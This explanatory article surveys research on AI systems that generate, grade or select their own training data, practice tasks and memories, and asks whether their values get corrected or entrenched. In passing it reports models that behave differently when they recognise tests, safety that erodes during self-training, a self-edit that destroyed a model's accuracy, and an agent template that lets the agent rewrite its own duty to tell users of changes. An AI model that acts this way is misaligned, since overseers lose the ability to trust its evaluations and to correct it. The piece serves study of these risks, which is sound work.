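# AI systems that select their own training data, memories and curricula: do their values get corrected or entrenched?

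## What does it mean for an AI system to choose what it learns from?

A language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. For most of the technology's short history, engineers decided what the models learned from by gathering the text, paying workers to label it and picking the exercises. Models now do part of that work. Some write and grade examples that are later used to train them, some set their own practice problems, and some choose what to write in notes they keep between conversations. What a system learns from affects its skill, but also how readily it refuses a dangerous request, whether it flatters people and how much risk it takes with their money. A system that chooses what it learns from therefore influences its own future values.

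### How a model learns

A language model consists mostly of weights, a very large set of numbers that set how strongly each part of the network affects the next. Training adjusts these weights, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides it into stages. During pre-training, developers run the model on an enormous amount of material, much of it from the internet, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the model's mistakes. This produces a base model with broad knowledge. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves.

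The simplest post-training method is fine-tuning, or further training on a chosen set of examples. A model that trains on a few thousand courteous answers becomes more courteous. Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one marked as better. It adjusts the model's weights to make the better answer more likely and the worse one less likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a common version, and it includes a penalty for moving too far from the model that the round began with. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. The score may come from human ratings or from an automatic check of mathematics or code.

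Human ratings are slow and expensive, so developers often have a model do the grading. They give it a question, some answers and a description of what counts as good, and accept its judgment. The judge is the model, person or test that decides which examples to keep.

Developers use the same methods to instil values. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) lists human feedback, character training (which aims to give a model a chosen personality) and Constitutional AI, in which a model grades answers against written principles. The intended values are the conduct and priorities that the developers want.

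An agent is a model with extra software that lets it plan, use tools such as a web browser, and carry out tasks with many steps. That software often includes persistent memory, which is text, files or reusable procedures that the agent saves and reads again in later sessions. So an agent, unlike a bare model, can change while its weights stay the same, because the text it reads at the start of each session can grow.

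A change to an agent's weights can affect any of its answers, and it is very hard to interpret by looking at the numbers. A note is plain text that a person can open, correct or delete. It has an effect only when the agent reads it, and even then the agent may not follow it. Anthropic states in the documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, that Claude treats memory files as context, not as enforced settings. Experience can also move from notes into weights. *ENGRAM* (2026) describes a method that trains an agent on its remembered experience and removes a memory only after comparing the updated model without its memories against the old model with them.

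### What a system can select

A system may select its training data. Suppose a shop wants its model to write better replies to complaints. The model drafts six replies to each complaint, a judge keeps the best two, and the shop fine-tunes the model on those.

An AI system may choose its own practice tasks. For example, an agent learning office software reviews its recent failures, finds that most involved spreadsheets, and sets itself more spreadsheet exercises, each a little harder than the last. The choice and order of such tasks is a curriculum. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar real system, SEAgent, which finds the steps where recent attempts went wrong and generates tasks of increasing difficulty around them.

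An AI system may also select its memories. For example, a programmer tells a coding assistant which package installer to use, the assistant saves a note, and the next week it uses that installer without a reminder. Claude Code has this feature, called "auto memory". Training examples, practice tasks and memory entries all count as lessons here, because the system learns something from each.

Some evidence suggests that a model's choices would not be neutral. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) offered 20 models pairs of tasks and made each model carry out the one it chose. All 20 tended to avoid questions whose honest answer the asker would not welcome, and they ranked requests for ethical judgments low. If a model with these tendencies chose its own training exercises, it might skip the practice in honesty it most needed. This is an extrapolation, because the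 models were not trained on the tasks they chose.

### The parts of a learning loop

A learning loop is a repeated cycle in which a system produces candidate lessons, some of them survive a selection, and the survivors change the system. Shao and colleagues write one turn of the cycle as

θᵢ₊₁ = f(θᵢ, τᵢ, rᵢ)

Here θ stands for everything about the agent that can change (its model, memory, tools and workflow), τᵢ is the record of what it did on task i, rᵢ is the feedback on that attempt, and f is the rule that turns experience into an update. The formula is a little too compact for a question about values, because the feedback may be a test result from the outside world or the agent's criticism of its own work, and both are written as rᵢ.

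We can split the loop into four parts: who proposes the lessons, who judges them, how the kept lessons change the system, and what outside signal enters. An outside signal is information that doesn't come from the system being changed, such as a test result or a human rating.

*Value Dynamics*, a five-week project by one researcher, runs a small but complete version of the loop. The researcher fine-tuned small open models to have a particular leaning, such as a preference for risky gambles. In each round, the model writes six candidate answers to every prompt. A judge compares each candidate with an alternative answer and keeps the two it prefers, and the model trains on those two. Before the next round, the researcher measures the leaning again on prompts that were not in the training data. The amount of outside signal depends wholly on the judge. A judge that always favours the cautious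 answer adds a great deal, while a copy of the same model would add none.

Other loops fill the four places differently. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) ran a DPO loop with almost no judge. The loop always marks the latest model's answer as better and the original model's answer as worse, to imitate users who keep preferring the newest version. In *SEABench*, Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) studied personal assistants whose weights never change. Such an agent reflects on how a task went, logs what it learned, and then promotes the log into its standing instructions, memory procedures or reusable skills.

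| Loop | Proposes lessons | Judges them | What changes | Outside signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Value Dynamics* | The model | A model or a fixed rule, depending on the run | Weights | The judge's preferences, where they differ from the model's |
| Roe and colleagues, DPO loop | The latest model | A fixed rule: the newer answer wins | Weights | None after the examples that plant the trait |
| Das and colleagues | The agent | The agent | Instructions, memory procedures or skills | Feedback on whether the task succeeded |
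| Claude Code's auto memory | Claude | Claude, by likely future usefulness | Notes | The user's corrections and edits |

An outside signal may carry no direct information about values. Das and colleagues let their agents see how well they had completed each task, but scored safety separately and never showed the agents that score.

### Degrees of self-direction

Models have supplied training text for years without directing the training. In distillation, for example, developers train a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher", but people pick the teacher and set up the training. A system directs more of its own learning when a model selects the training material under instructions that people wrote, and more still when it also invents the tasks.

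When an AI system selects its own memories, the human's role can be reduced to choosing a setting. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduced "dreaming", a scheduled process that reviews an agent's past sessions, extracts patterns and curates its memories, while the developer decides how much control to keep. Claude Code's auto memory is on by default in local sessions, and Claude decides what is worth saving without being asked. OpenClaw, a personal agent that may have access to its user's messages, files and calendar, goes further. Its *SOUL.md template* is a starting text for a file that describes the agent's character and that the agent reads at each session. The template describes the file as "yours to evolve" and includes a request to inform the user of any change, but the agent may rewrite that request too.

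In *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025) define the field by the "locus of autonomy". They count an agent as self-evolving if it makes lasting changes to its own weights, context, tools or structure in response to its own experience, with the aim of performing better later. These agents range from "proto-evolution", such as a model that repeatedly trains on its own filtered answers, to agents that diagnose and rebuild themselves unaided, which they considered more an aspiration than a norm in 2025. They exclude ordinary distillation because its data are unrelated to the agent's own history. That boundary suits a survey of agents, but it seems narrow for a question about values, since a model may also take on tendencies from text that its predecessors wrote.

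### How researchers measure a value

Experimenters can't observe a model's values directly, so they measure traits, which are behavioural tendencies on prompts that were not part of the training. If they reused training prompts, a model might score well by repeating memorised answers. *Value Dynamics* measures the gambling model's trait as the share of answers that choose the risky option. Roe and colleagues had a second model, GPT-4o-mini, rate each answer from 1 to 100 for traits such as sycophancy or misanthropy, and separately for coherence. They counted a trait as amplified only if its score in the fourth round or later was at least 15 points above the starting model's, a margin they chose to avoid mistaking noise in the ratings for a real change. Das and colleagues paired every self-changing agent with an otherwise identical agent that could not change, which helps to separate the effects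 of the loop from chance.

Such scores are useful, but they measure less than what people usually mean by a value, and they depend on how the questions are asked. *STONIC* (2026) points out that value questionnaires infer priorities from answers, and that recognising a value in a text is different from preferring it. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared the values that 24 models endorsed in the abstract with the values their choices favoured in concrete dilemmas. For one large Llama model, the correlation between the two rankings was about 0.2 when it had to pick a side every time, and about 0.7 when it could answer "equal" or "depends" to the abstract questions. When models could also decline to take sides in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them.

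This is hard to reconcile with Wang and colleagues' finding that preferences grew stronger and more consistent in more capable models. Wang's team forced a choice on every trial, a practice Mahajan's team criticizes for producing apparent preferences where a model may have none. But one study covered everyday tasks and the other moral dilemmas, so both may be right. Wang and colleagues also treat a preference purely as a disposition to choose, which lets them set aside whether models feel anything. Experiments on learning loops nearly always do the same.

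Models may also act differently when they recognise a test. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked 12 models to distinguish transcripts of evaluations from transcripts of real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each commercial family did best. This shows that models can often tell the two apart, but not that they behave differently as a result. Still, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to judge a leading model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested.

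A deeper problem would remain even if no model ever noticed a test. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines a training environment as ambiguous between two goals when both make the same behaviour optimal in every situation the training covers. Being honest and looking honest to graders could be two such goals. An assistant with either goal would get the same scores until a situation arose in which the graders could not see what the assistant was doing. Traits are also linked, so a loop can shift one that nobody is tracking. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* cites a finding that training models to be more empathetic can make them more likely to promote conspiracy theories.

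### Four outcomes

Suppose designers want a model to recommend the risky option in 20 of 100 questions about money, and it starts at 60 before going through several rounds of a learning loop. If it ends at 30, the loop has produced correction, because the trait moved towards the intended values. If it ends near 60, the result is preservation. If it ends at 90, the result is amplification, the growth of a trait the system already had. Erosion is the loss of a trained trait as a side effect of learning something else. For example, the model's score on money questions might stay the same while its refusals of requests to help with fraud fall from 95 in 100 to 50. Shao and colleagues found this kind of erosion in models that trained on self-generated tasks, and every model became less safe on standard tests.

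A trait score alone doesn't show which of these has happened. Roe and colleagues call any fall in a trait "decay", which would cover both a welcome fall in misanthropy and an unwelcome fall in truthfulness. Growth can also count as correction, if the trait was good but began too weak. The labels apply only once someone has specified the intended values. Entrenchment, the usual worry about these systems, covers the preservation and amplification of traits that were wrong to begin with.

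When an AI system selects its own training data, practice tasks or memories, its current values influence what it learns next. Both hopes and fears about self-directed learning start from this fact. A system with mostly good values might choose material that corrects its flaws, or it might equally choose material that agrees with the values it already has, including the flawed ones. The question is whether, over repeated rounds of selection, its values move towards what its designers intended, stay where they were, grow more extreme or wear away.

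## How do models write and grade their own training data?

The simplest learning loop uses a single model both to write answers and to select which of them it will be trained on. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) built such a loop at Meta and New York University in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. Much of the later work extends their design or tries to fix it.

### A model that scores its own answers

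Yuan's team started with Llama 2 70B, an open model with 70 billion weights, and first fine-tuned it on two sets of examples. About 3,200 were requests with good answers that people had written. Another 1,630 taught the model to grade, and each included a request, an answer, a short justification and a score out of five. A model wrote the justifications and scores, but the researchers kept only those that ranked answers in the same order as human raters had, so human preferences had shaped the judge before the loop began.

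Each round then runs as follows:

1. A model writes new requests in the style of the human ones. In the main experiments a separate, unchanging Llama model did this, although the researchers also tried letting the trained model write its own.
2. The model in training writes four answers to each request.
3. The same model scores every answer three times, and the loop takes the average.
4. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers become a "better" and "worse" pair, unless their scores are equal, and DPO trains the model on the pairs.

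The updated model writes and grades the training data for the next round. Adding only the high-scoring answers to the training data did not help, so the contrast between good and bad answers seems to matter.

The judge marks each answer against a written scheme, with points for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. No point depends on whether the answer is honest or would help someone do harm. The wording of the scheme makes a large difference. When choosing the better of two answers, an early version of the model agreed with human raters 65.1% of the time with this scheme, but only 26.6% of the time with another five-point scheme that described levels of quality instead of adding up points. People wrote the scheme, even though the method is called self-rewarding. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, finds that many successors also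 keep human-written prompts, human-designed judging formats or an initial stage of supervised training.

| | Iteration 1 (human examples only) | Iteration 2 | Iteration 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | 9.94% | 15.38% | 20.44% |
| Judge's agreement with human raters on pairs of answers | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Average answer length, relative to iteration 1 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 2.3 |

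The win rate doubled in two rounds of self-training. The judge also improved, although self-training gave it no further practice in judging. Yuan and colleagues suggest that it graded better because it had become better at following instructions in general. Most of the judge's improvement still came from the human-ranked grading examples, which had raised its agreement from 65.1% to 78.7%. The two rounds of self-training added three points.

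The win rate may partly reflect the growth in length, because another model, GPT-4, judged the contests, and model judges tend to rate longer answers more highly. Human judges ranked the versions in the same order in a blind comparison on 50 requests, but those judges were the researchers themselves. Gains were smaller in mathematics and reasoning than in writing or the humanities, which led the researchers to conclude that the method mainly helps a model use what it already knows. They expected the improvement to level off in realistic settings and called their results preliminary because they had run three iterations in a single setting.

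### A model that writes its own study notes

In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) describe SEAL, a system that reads new material and writes a "self-edit", which is text for its own fine-tuning, a choice of training settings, or both. SEAL does not grade anything. They compare it to a student who rewrites lecture notes before an exam because the rewritten notes are easier to learn from.

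SEAL has one loop inside another. The inner loop fine-tunes the model on its self-edit:

θ′ = SFT(θ, SE)

Here θ is the model's weights, SE is the self-edit and SFT is ordinary fine-tuning. The outer loop tests the updated model θ′ on a task and gives the self-edit a reward of 1 if θ′ does better than θ did, and 0 otherwise. The model then trains on the rewarded self-edits, which makes it more likely to write similar ones. Over time it should learn which kinds of self-edits it learns best from.

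In the main test, Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, read encyclopedia-style passages from SQuAD, a standard reading-comprehension collection. It listed implications of each passage and trained on the passage together with the list. It then answered questions without seeing the passage. For each passage, the outer loop kept only the best of five self-edits. The table gives the share of questions the model answered correctly when it studied one passage at a time and when it studied 200 together.

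| What the model trained on | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| The passage and the model's own notes, before the outer loop | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| The passage and notes by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| The passage and the model's own notes, after the outer loop | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Training on the raw passage taught the model almost nothing. After two rounds of the outer loop, training on its own notes helped it about as much as training on notes from GPT-4.1, a much stronger model, and helped more when it had 200 passages to learn.

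The other test used puzzles from ARC, in which a solver must work out a rule from a few coloured grids. A model with a billion weights chose from a menu of ways to vary the examples and settings for training on them. Its choices led to a correct solution 72.5% of the time, compared with 20% before the outer loop and 0% with no fine-tuning. Settings that people had worked out by hand succeeded every time. The researchers used 11 training puzzles and 8 test puzzles, all picked because a small model could solve them with the right settings. The result therefore shows that a model can learn to configure its own training, but it is weak evidence of how often this would work.

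As the model made self-edits for a stream of passages, SEAL also gradually reduced its accuracy on the earlier ones, though accuracy did not collapse. The reward did not discourage this. The method also takes a lot of computation, because each reward requires a small training run. Testing one self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds, and a round of the reading experiment needed 750 such runs and about six hours on two high-end processors.

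The most important difference between SEAL and self-rewarding is the source of the reward. People chose SEAL's test and wrote the reference answers, so however the model changes its notes, it can't raise its score by lowering the standard. In Yuan's self-rewarding loop, the training that changes the answers also changes the judge. Zweiger and colleagues argue that self-rewarding methods are limited by how well the model can already evaluate.

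SEAL's protection comes from an outside test, so the model can learn this way only where somebody has supplied one. Zweiger's team suggest that a model might write its own test questions while it can still see the passage. That would extend the method to any text but remove much of the outside signal.

### Why grading can be easier than writing

A model can learn from its own grades even though they contain no information from outside it. The usual explanation is that recognising a good answer is often easier than producing one. For example, someone who can't solve a Sudoku can still check a finished grid. In language models, researchers call this difference the generation–verification gap.

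Suppose a model solves a type of problem 40% of the time and makes four independent attempts at each one. The chance that at least one attempt is right is 1 − 0.6⁴, or about 87%. If the model can reliably pick out a right answer when there is one, it trains on answers that are right about 87% of the time, compared with 40% for the answers it writes. If it picks at random, the chosen answers are right 40% of the time and it learns nothing. If it rates wrong answers above right ones, the figure is below 40% and training makes the model worse.

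Some models are too weak to benefit from training on data they generate. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) describes models of several sizes that trained on preference pairs they had made from logic puzzles. A model with one billion weights went from 7.8% to 8.4% correct, while a model with four billion improved by 31.2% relative to its starting accuracy. On these puzzles, a model seemed to need a starting accuracy of about 30% before its judgments contained more signal than noise.

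The gap between how well models check answers and how well they write them also depends on the subject. A person who has never learned a composer's date of birth will not recognise it in a list, and the same may be true of models. *The Future of Facts* (2026) notes that self-improvement methods generally assume models check better than they write, and cites earlier work that found no gap for one model on factual questions. It attributes that result to facts that appeared very often in the model's training data, so the gap may still exist for other facts. It also cites cases in which models write better than they check.

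In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), training a model to produce solutions did not improve its ability to check them, but training it to check did improve its solutions. Judge accuracy did rise in Yuan's experiment, but Yuan's team measured agreement with human taste in general conversation, while the later work tested reasoning, so the two results may be about different abilities.

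It is much less clear how the gap applies to values. A sum has a right answer regardless of the model's judgement, but a model's verdict on whether an answer is too flattering partly reflects its own preference for flattery. If that preference is equally strong when the model writes and when it judges, grading will correct nothing. The gap could still be useful where a model endorses conduct that it does not practise. Mahajan and colleagues found that the values models endorse in the abstract often differ from the ones they act on. A judge that applied the endorsed values might move the model's conduct towards them, but it might move it further away if its verdicts on particular answers follow its habits. None of the experiments on the gap described here tested either possibility.

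### When the judge is wrong

Model judges have known biases. *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points to research that found judges favouring answers for their position or length, and to self-preference, in which a judge rates its own writing above equally good writing by others.

In a self-rewarding loop, self-preference matters only if it is stronger for the candidates most typical of the model. All four candidates come from the same model, so a judge that added half a point to each would leave their order unchanged. If the judge favoured the most typical answers, the loop would keep choosing them, and each round would strengthen the model's existing tendencies. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a version of self-rewarding that favours typical answers by design, because an answer's score is the probability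 the model assigns to it.

Judges can also be too confident. Suppose two replies to the same complaint are both good, but one is slightly warmer and the other slightly shorter. The judge has to choose one, and DPO then trains the model as if that choice were certain. If the judge chose the warmer reply arbitrarily, the trained model, which becomes the next judge, may now have a real preference for warmth. Wang, He and colleagues (2024) argue in *CREAM* that such small errors accumulate over the rounds.

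They worked mostly with models of about seven billion weights, which are poor at following a marking scheme. So they scored each answer by how much more likely the model had become to write it:

r(x, y) = log π(y | x) − log π₀(y | x)

In this formula x is the prompt, y is an answer, π is the probability that the current model gives the answer, and π₀ is the probability that the original model gave it.

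CREAM's remedy is to ask the previous round's model for a second opinion. Both models rank the same five answers, and the method calculates C, the share of pairs that they put in the same order. Five answers make ten pairs, so if the rankings agree on eight of them, C is 0.8. The next round of training then minimises

L = C · L(better, worse) + (1 − C) · L(worse, better)

The first term is the ordinary DPO loss, and the second is the same loss with the labels swapped. When C is 1, the model trains as usual. When C is 0.5, the two terms balance, so training favours neither answer. The algorithm averages C over all prompts, so it adjusts how strongly the model learns in a whole round, not how strongly it learns from each doubtful pair.

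The researchers tested this on five sets of science, common-sense and arithmetic questions. With Llama 2, plain self-rewarding lowered average accuracy from 49.35% to 40.08% in two rounds, while CREAM raised it to 50.51%. With the stronger Llama 3, plain self-rewarding raised accuracy from 80.24% to 80.71%, and CREAM raised it to 83.37%. An external judge that could also see the correct labels reached 59.35% with Llama 2 but finished slightly behind CREAM with Llama 3. For the weaker model, then, outside information helped much more than agreement with its own earlier version.

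Agreement between two versions of a judge shows that its verdicts are stable, not that they are right. By the final round, successive CREAM judges had an agreement rate of 0.92 on Llama 3, but the method's accuracy at ranking answers was no better than about 70%. I expect this limitation to matter more for values than for arithmetic.

A judge that consistently favored flattery would rank responses the same way in every round, so the consistency score C would stay close to 1 and the loop would train on those rankings at full strength. *ConsistRM* (2026) uses consistency to train the judge itself without human labels, and the same concern seems to apply there.

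Zhu and colleagues tested how accurately a model must judge its own answers for self-rewarding to improve them. One of their tasks was giving safe answers to risky questions, and they measured accuracy by how often the model's verdicts matched GPT-5's. For one Llama model with eight billion weights, the match at the start was 84.8%, and three rounds of self-rewarding raised the quality of its answers from 89.9% to 92.2%. The researchers then repeated the experiment after flipping some of the model's correct verdicts. With a starting match of about 80.6%, the gain almost vanished, and at 72.1%, answer quality fell by 13.3 points. At 17.0%, answer quality fell to 11.6%, so the model had lost nearly all of the behaviour being tested.

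To separate the damage done by bad grades from the damage done by a changing judge, they also ran a parallel version in which the judge stayed frozen in its original state while the writer kept learning. The two runs shared their first update. After that, at the 72.1% level, answer quality fell a further 12.8 points with the changing judge and 0.1 points with the frozen one. Most of the later harm therefore came from changes in the judge.

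The same weights write the answers and grade them, so an update that improves the model's answers can also improve its judgment, which fits what Yuan's team saw. But if bad grades push the weights in a direction that harms judgment, the next set of grades will be worse. Zhu's team proved this for a single small update and left the behaviour over many rounds as an open problem.

A model in a self-rewarding loop can get worse even without tampering. On the safety task, the answer quality of a smaller Llama model, with three billion weights, fell from 88.6% to 45.4% over three ordinary rounds of self-rewarding. The three larger models held steady or improved. To limit the decline, the researchers worked out which changes to the weights would alter the judge's verdicts on 16 sample answers, and halved that component of every update. The small model then finished at 84.4%, still below where it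 began. All these figures are based on treating GPT-5's opinion as correct, so they measure agreement with another model and not directly with people.

### What the 2026 successors changed

Several teams have given the model more control over SEAL's self-edits. SEAL's designers wrote the instruction that told the model what kind of notes to produce. In *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (Cheong, Cong and colleagues, 2026), the model wrote this instruction itself and also chose the main training settings. Its best result on the reading questions was 45.1%, compared with 50.3% for the best human-written instruction. Its ideas also became more alike very quickly. Showing the model an archive of its best and worst past instructions improved its accuracy but could speed up this loss of variety.

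Others worked on forgetting. Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consolidating Language Models*, trained a model to choose which of its own layers to update when it reads something new. The reward is u − λf, where u measures how well the model learned the new material, f measures how much it lost of the old, and λ sets the balance between them. This improved both learning and retention over the methods they compared it with. Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Need Sleep*, first move recent knowledge into newly activated weights, and only then let the model "dream", which here means training on SEAL-style examples that it wrote itself. (Anthropic's memory feature of the same name works differently and leaves the weights alone.)

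Zhang and Li (2026), in *Recursive Self-Editing*, dropped the training data altogether. They gave a model with 27 billion weights tools for inspecting its own network, and had it write programs that alter the weights directly. In each generation, the model examines its right and wrong answers to mathematics problems and proposes up to eight edits. The system tests every edit on 500 held-out problems and adopts the best one only if the edited model outscores the current one. The edited model then writes the next set of edits.

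Over five generations, accuracy on those 500 hidden problems rose from 73.95% to 76.45%. On a separate set not used for selection, it rose from 76.30% to 77.75%. The smaller gain is more trustworthy, because choosing the best of eight candidates on the same problems every time will favour some edits that were just lucky. The final generation produced no improvement.

Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, got a larger gain, 6.6 points on unseen problems, also with a model of 27 billion weights. Part of the gain came from fixing a fault in which the model repeated itself until it ran out of space and never gave an answer. Each session started from the original weights, so the edits did not build on one another as they did for Zhang and Li. The model saw the result of one test on reserved problems in each session, then decided whether to submit its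 edit. It chose not to submit in five of the first eight sessions.

Smaller models showed poorer judgment. In an earlier version of the experiment, without the reserved test, a model with nine billion weights submitted an edit that cut its own accuracy from 47.5% to zero. Zhang and Li's rule would have rejected that edit automatically. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) describes a similar rule for a system that chooses its own training recipes. A retrained model must beat the best one so far, and the component that proposes the change cannot influence the evaluation.

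These designs give the model more freedom to propose training data but less control over what it keeps. Some methods still rely on self-grading. The survey of reasoning models describes Meta-Rewarding, in which a model also compares its own judgments and trains on the better ones.

### Skill and values

Almost all of these results concern skill. SEAL rewarded accuracy on reading questions and puzzles, CREAM's tests covered science, common sense and arithmetic, and the weight-editing experiments used mathematics. Yuan's team listed safety evaluation as future work. They hoped that a judge that improves each round would catch harder safety problems in later rounds, but did not test this.

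Zhu's experiment comes closest to a test of values, and its results were mixed. Self-rewarding made some models' answers to risky questions slightly better and one model's much worse. The experiment covers only one kind of conduct, so it would not show whether a model had become more flattering or more willing to gamble with someone's money.

An outside test can detect only changes in what it measures. Zhang and Li's hidden test contains only mathematical problems, so an edit that improved a model's mathematics but weakened its refusals would pass. Zhang and Li store each accepted edit so that a person can inspect or reverse it, but someone would first have to notice that the refusals had changed.

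## What decides where a learning loop ends up?

Self-rewarding methods, self-editing methods and their successors all produce candidates, keep a few, and shift the model towards the ones they keep. Natural selection has the same form, and biologists' equations for it apply to learning loops with little change. They show how the same selection rule can correct one model's values and entrench another's, depending on where each model starts.

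### One trait, three judges

Suppose users show a model work that contains a mistake. Some of the model's answers point the mistake out, as its designers intend, and the rest flatter the user. Let p be the share of answers that point it out. A judge keeps these intended answers at a rate wA and the flattering ones at a rate wB. Training then refits the model so that its new answers have the same mix as the kept ones. The new share is

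p′ = p·wA / (p·wA + (1 − p)·wB)

The numerator counts the intended answers that survive, and the denominator counts all surviving answers. The judge affects the result only through the ratio of wA to wB.

If the judge has no preference, the two rates are equal and p stays where it is on average. But a loop keeps a limited number of answers, so luck affects the mix. If it keeps 100 answers from a model at 50%, the number of intended ones will typically be off from 50 by about five, and the next round starts from the new share. These changes accumulate, in a process geneticists call drift, until one kind of answer has disappeared. With 100 kept answers, the chance that two random answers are of different kinds falls by 1% a round, so it halves in about 69 rounds. A model that starts at 80% has an 80% chance of ending with no flattery and a 20% chance of ending with only flattery.

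Now let the model judge itself by majority vote. It answers each question three times, and the loop trains it on whichever kind of answer appears at least twice. The chance that intended answers win is

p′ = p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 3p² − 2p³

The general formula still holds, but wA now rises with p, because an intended answer is more likely to survive when others like it are common.

Finally, if an outside judge keeps intended answers at twice the rate of flattering ones, each round doubles the odds of an intended answer, regardless of which answers the model would have kept.

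| Judge | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference (average over many runs) | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Majority of three own answers | 60% | 65% | 72% | 80% | 90% |
| Majority of three own answers | 40% | 35% | 28% | 20% | 10% |
| Outside judge, two to one | 40% | 57% | 73% | 84% | 91% |

The majority rule strengthens whichever behavior is already more common, regardless of what the designers intended. It therefore corrects the model that starts at 60% and entrenches the flattery of the one that starts at 40%. Every start above 50% leads to 100%, and every start below it leads to zero. Each side is a basin of attraction, a set of starting points from which a process ends at the same place. The philosophical argument that a nearly aligned agent would improve itself relies on a basin of this kind.

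An outside signal can change the result even when the model still judges itself. Suppose the loop takes the majority of three, and an outside judge then keeps intended results at twice the rate of flattering ones. The dividing line falls from 50% to about 22%, and the model that started at 40% rises to 52%, then 69%, then 87%. If the outside judge instead kept flattering results at twice the rate of intended ones, the line would rise to 78%, and even the model that started at 60% would decline.

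### Judges that stay fixed and judges that drift

Real models produce many kinds of answer, and judges score them. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) analysed this more general case in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. Their motivating example was image generators such as Midjourney, which offers four pictures for each request. Users pick a favourite, which ends up in the training data of later models. If a judge gives answer x a reward r(x) and chooses from a very large number of candidates, one round multiplies the probability of x by a factor proportional to e^r(x).

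Ferbach and colleagues proved that, with a fixed judge, each round raises the average of e^r, where r is the judge's score, by at least an amount proportional to the variance of e^r among the model's outputs. Over many rounds the variance shrinks to zero, and the model ends up producing only the highest-scoring answers that the original model could produce. They also found that t rounds have the same effect as one round of preference training in which the penalty for leaving the original model has strength 1/t, so ten rounds can move a model as far as one round with a tenth of the penalty.

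When a model grades its own outputs, training changes the judge as well as the model. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, studied a judge whose preferences move slightly each round towards the model's current outputs. Their judge represents human users whose tastes adapt to what they see, but the mathematics applies to any judge that drifts this way. If the model trains only on its own selected outputs, the loop can end with the model producing a single kind of output and the judge preferring it. Any kind of output can take that place, and a large enough early advantage decides which one does.

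They tested this on an image generator with ten classes. When the judge initially preferred aeroplanes, their share rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds. When it initially preferred cats, cats became dominant. Since all the classes began at similar shares, the judge's starting preference decided the outcome. That preference drifted slowly, by 1% of the distance per round, so the main runs resemble Ferbach's fixed judge more than a fast-changing one. However, the researchers report the same lock-in at other speeds.

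Mixing a fixed set of outside examples, called reference data, into every round changed this. When real photographs made up 90% of each training set, the classes stayed close to equal shares, whichever class the judge had first preferred. Wei and colleagues also proved that, with enough reference data, the loop reaches the same end point from any start. But the proof relies on worst-case bounds. At the experiment's settings, it would require generated data to make up less than a billionth of the mix, so it doesn't explain why the classes stayed balanced at 10%.

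The contents of the reference data mattered as well as the amount. The goal was for four of the ten classes to each keep at least an 8% share. A reference set weighted towards those classes achieved this while supplying only a third of the training data, but an evenly mixed set failed even when it supplied half. For values, the equivalent would be to keep adding examples of the conduct that the judge is likely to eliminate.

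### How far a trait moves in one round

In 1970 George Price published an equation that, as *The Mathematics of Evolution* (2022) puts it, splits any change in a population into natural selection and environmental change. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, derives it in a few lines. Suppose that answers of type i make up a share qᵢ of the total and have a trait score zᵢ, such as how flattering they are. Selection changes the share to qᵢ′ = wᵢqᵢ, where wᵢ is the rate at which the judge keeps that type, scaled so that the average rate is 1. The score of each type may also change, by Δzᵢ. The change in the average score is then

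Δz̄ = Σ(qᵢ′ − qᵢ)zᵢ + Σqᵢ′Δzᵢ = Cov(w, z) + E(w·Δz)

The first term measures selection, as the covariance between having the trait and being kept. The second is the average change in the trait from the kept answers to the retrained model. If 57% of the kept answers point out the user's mistake but the retrained model does so only 50% of the time, the second term is −7 percentage points.

This accounting is true by definition, so it holds for any loop but predicts nothing until someone supplies the numbers. It is useful because it separates the effects of a bad judge from those of bad learning. Frank uses it to relate natural selection to training algorithms, including the gradient methods that adjust a language model's weights. In both, a second factor determines how far the pressure to improve performance can move each trait. In natural selection, that factor is the available variation.

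The covariance equals the variance of the trait multiplied by the slope of w against z, which is how steeply the judge's keeping rate rises with the trait. For the outside judge and the model that starts at 40%, the scaled rates are 1.43 for intended answers and 0.71 for flattering ones, and the slope is their difference, 0.71. The variance is p(1 − p) = 0.24. Multiplying the slope by the variance gives 0.17, the rise from 40% to 57%.

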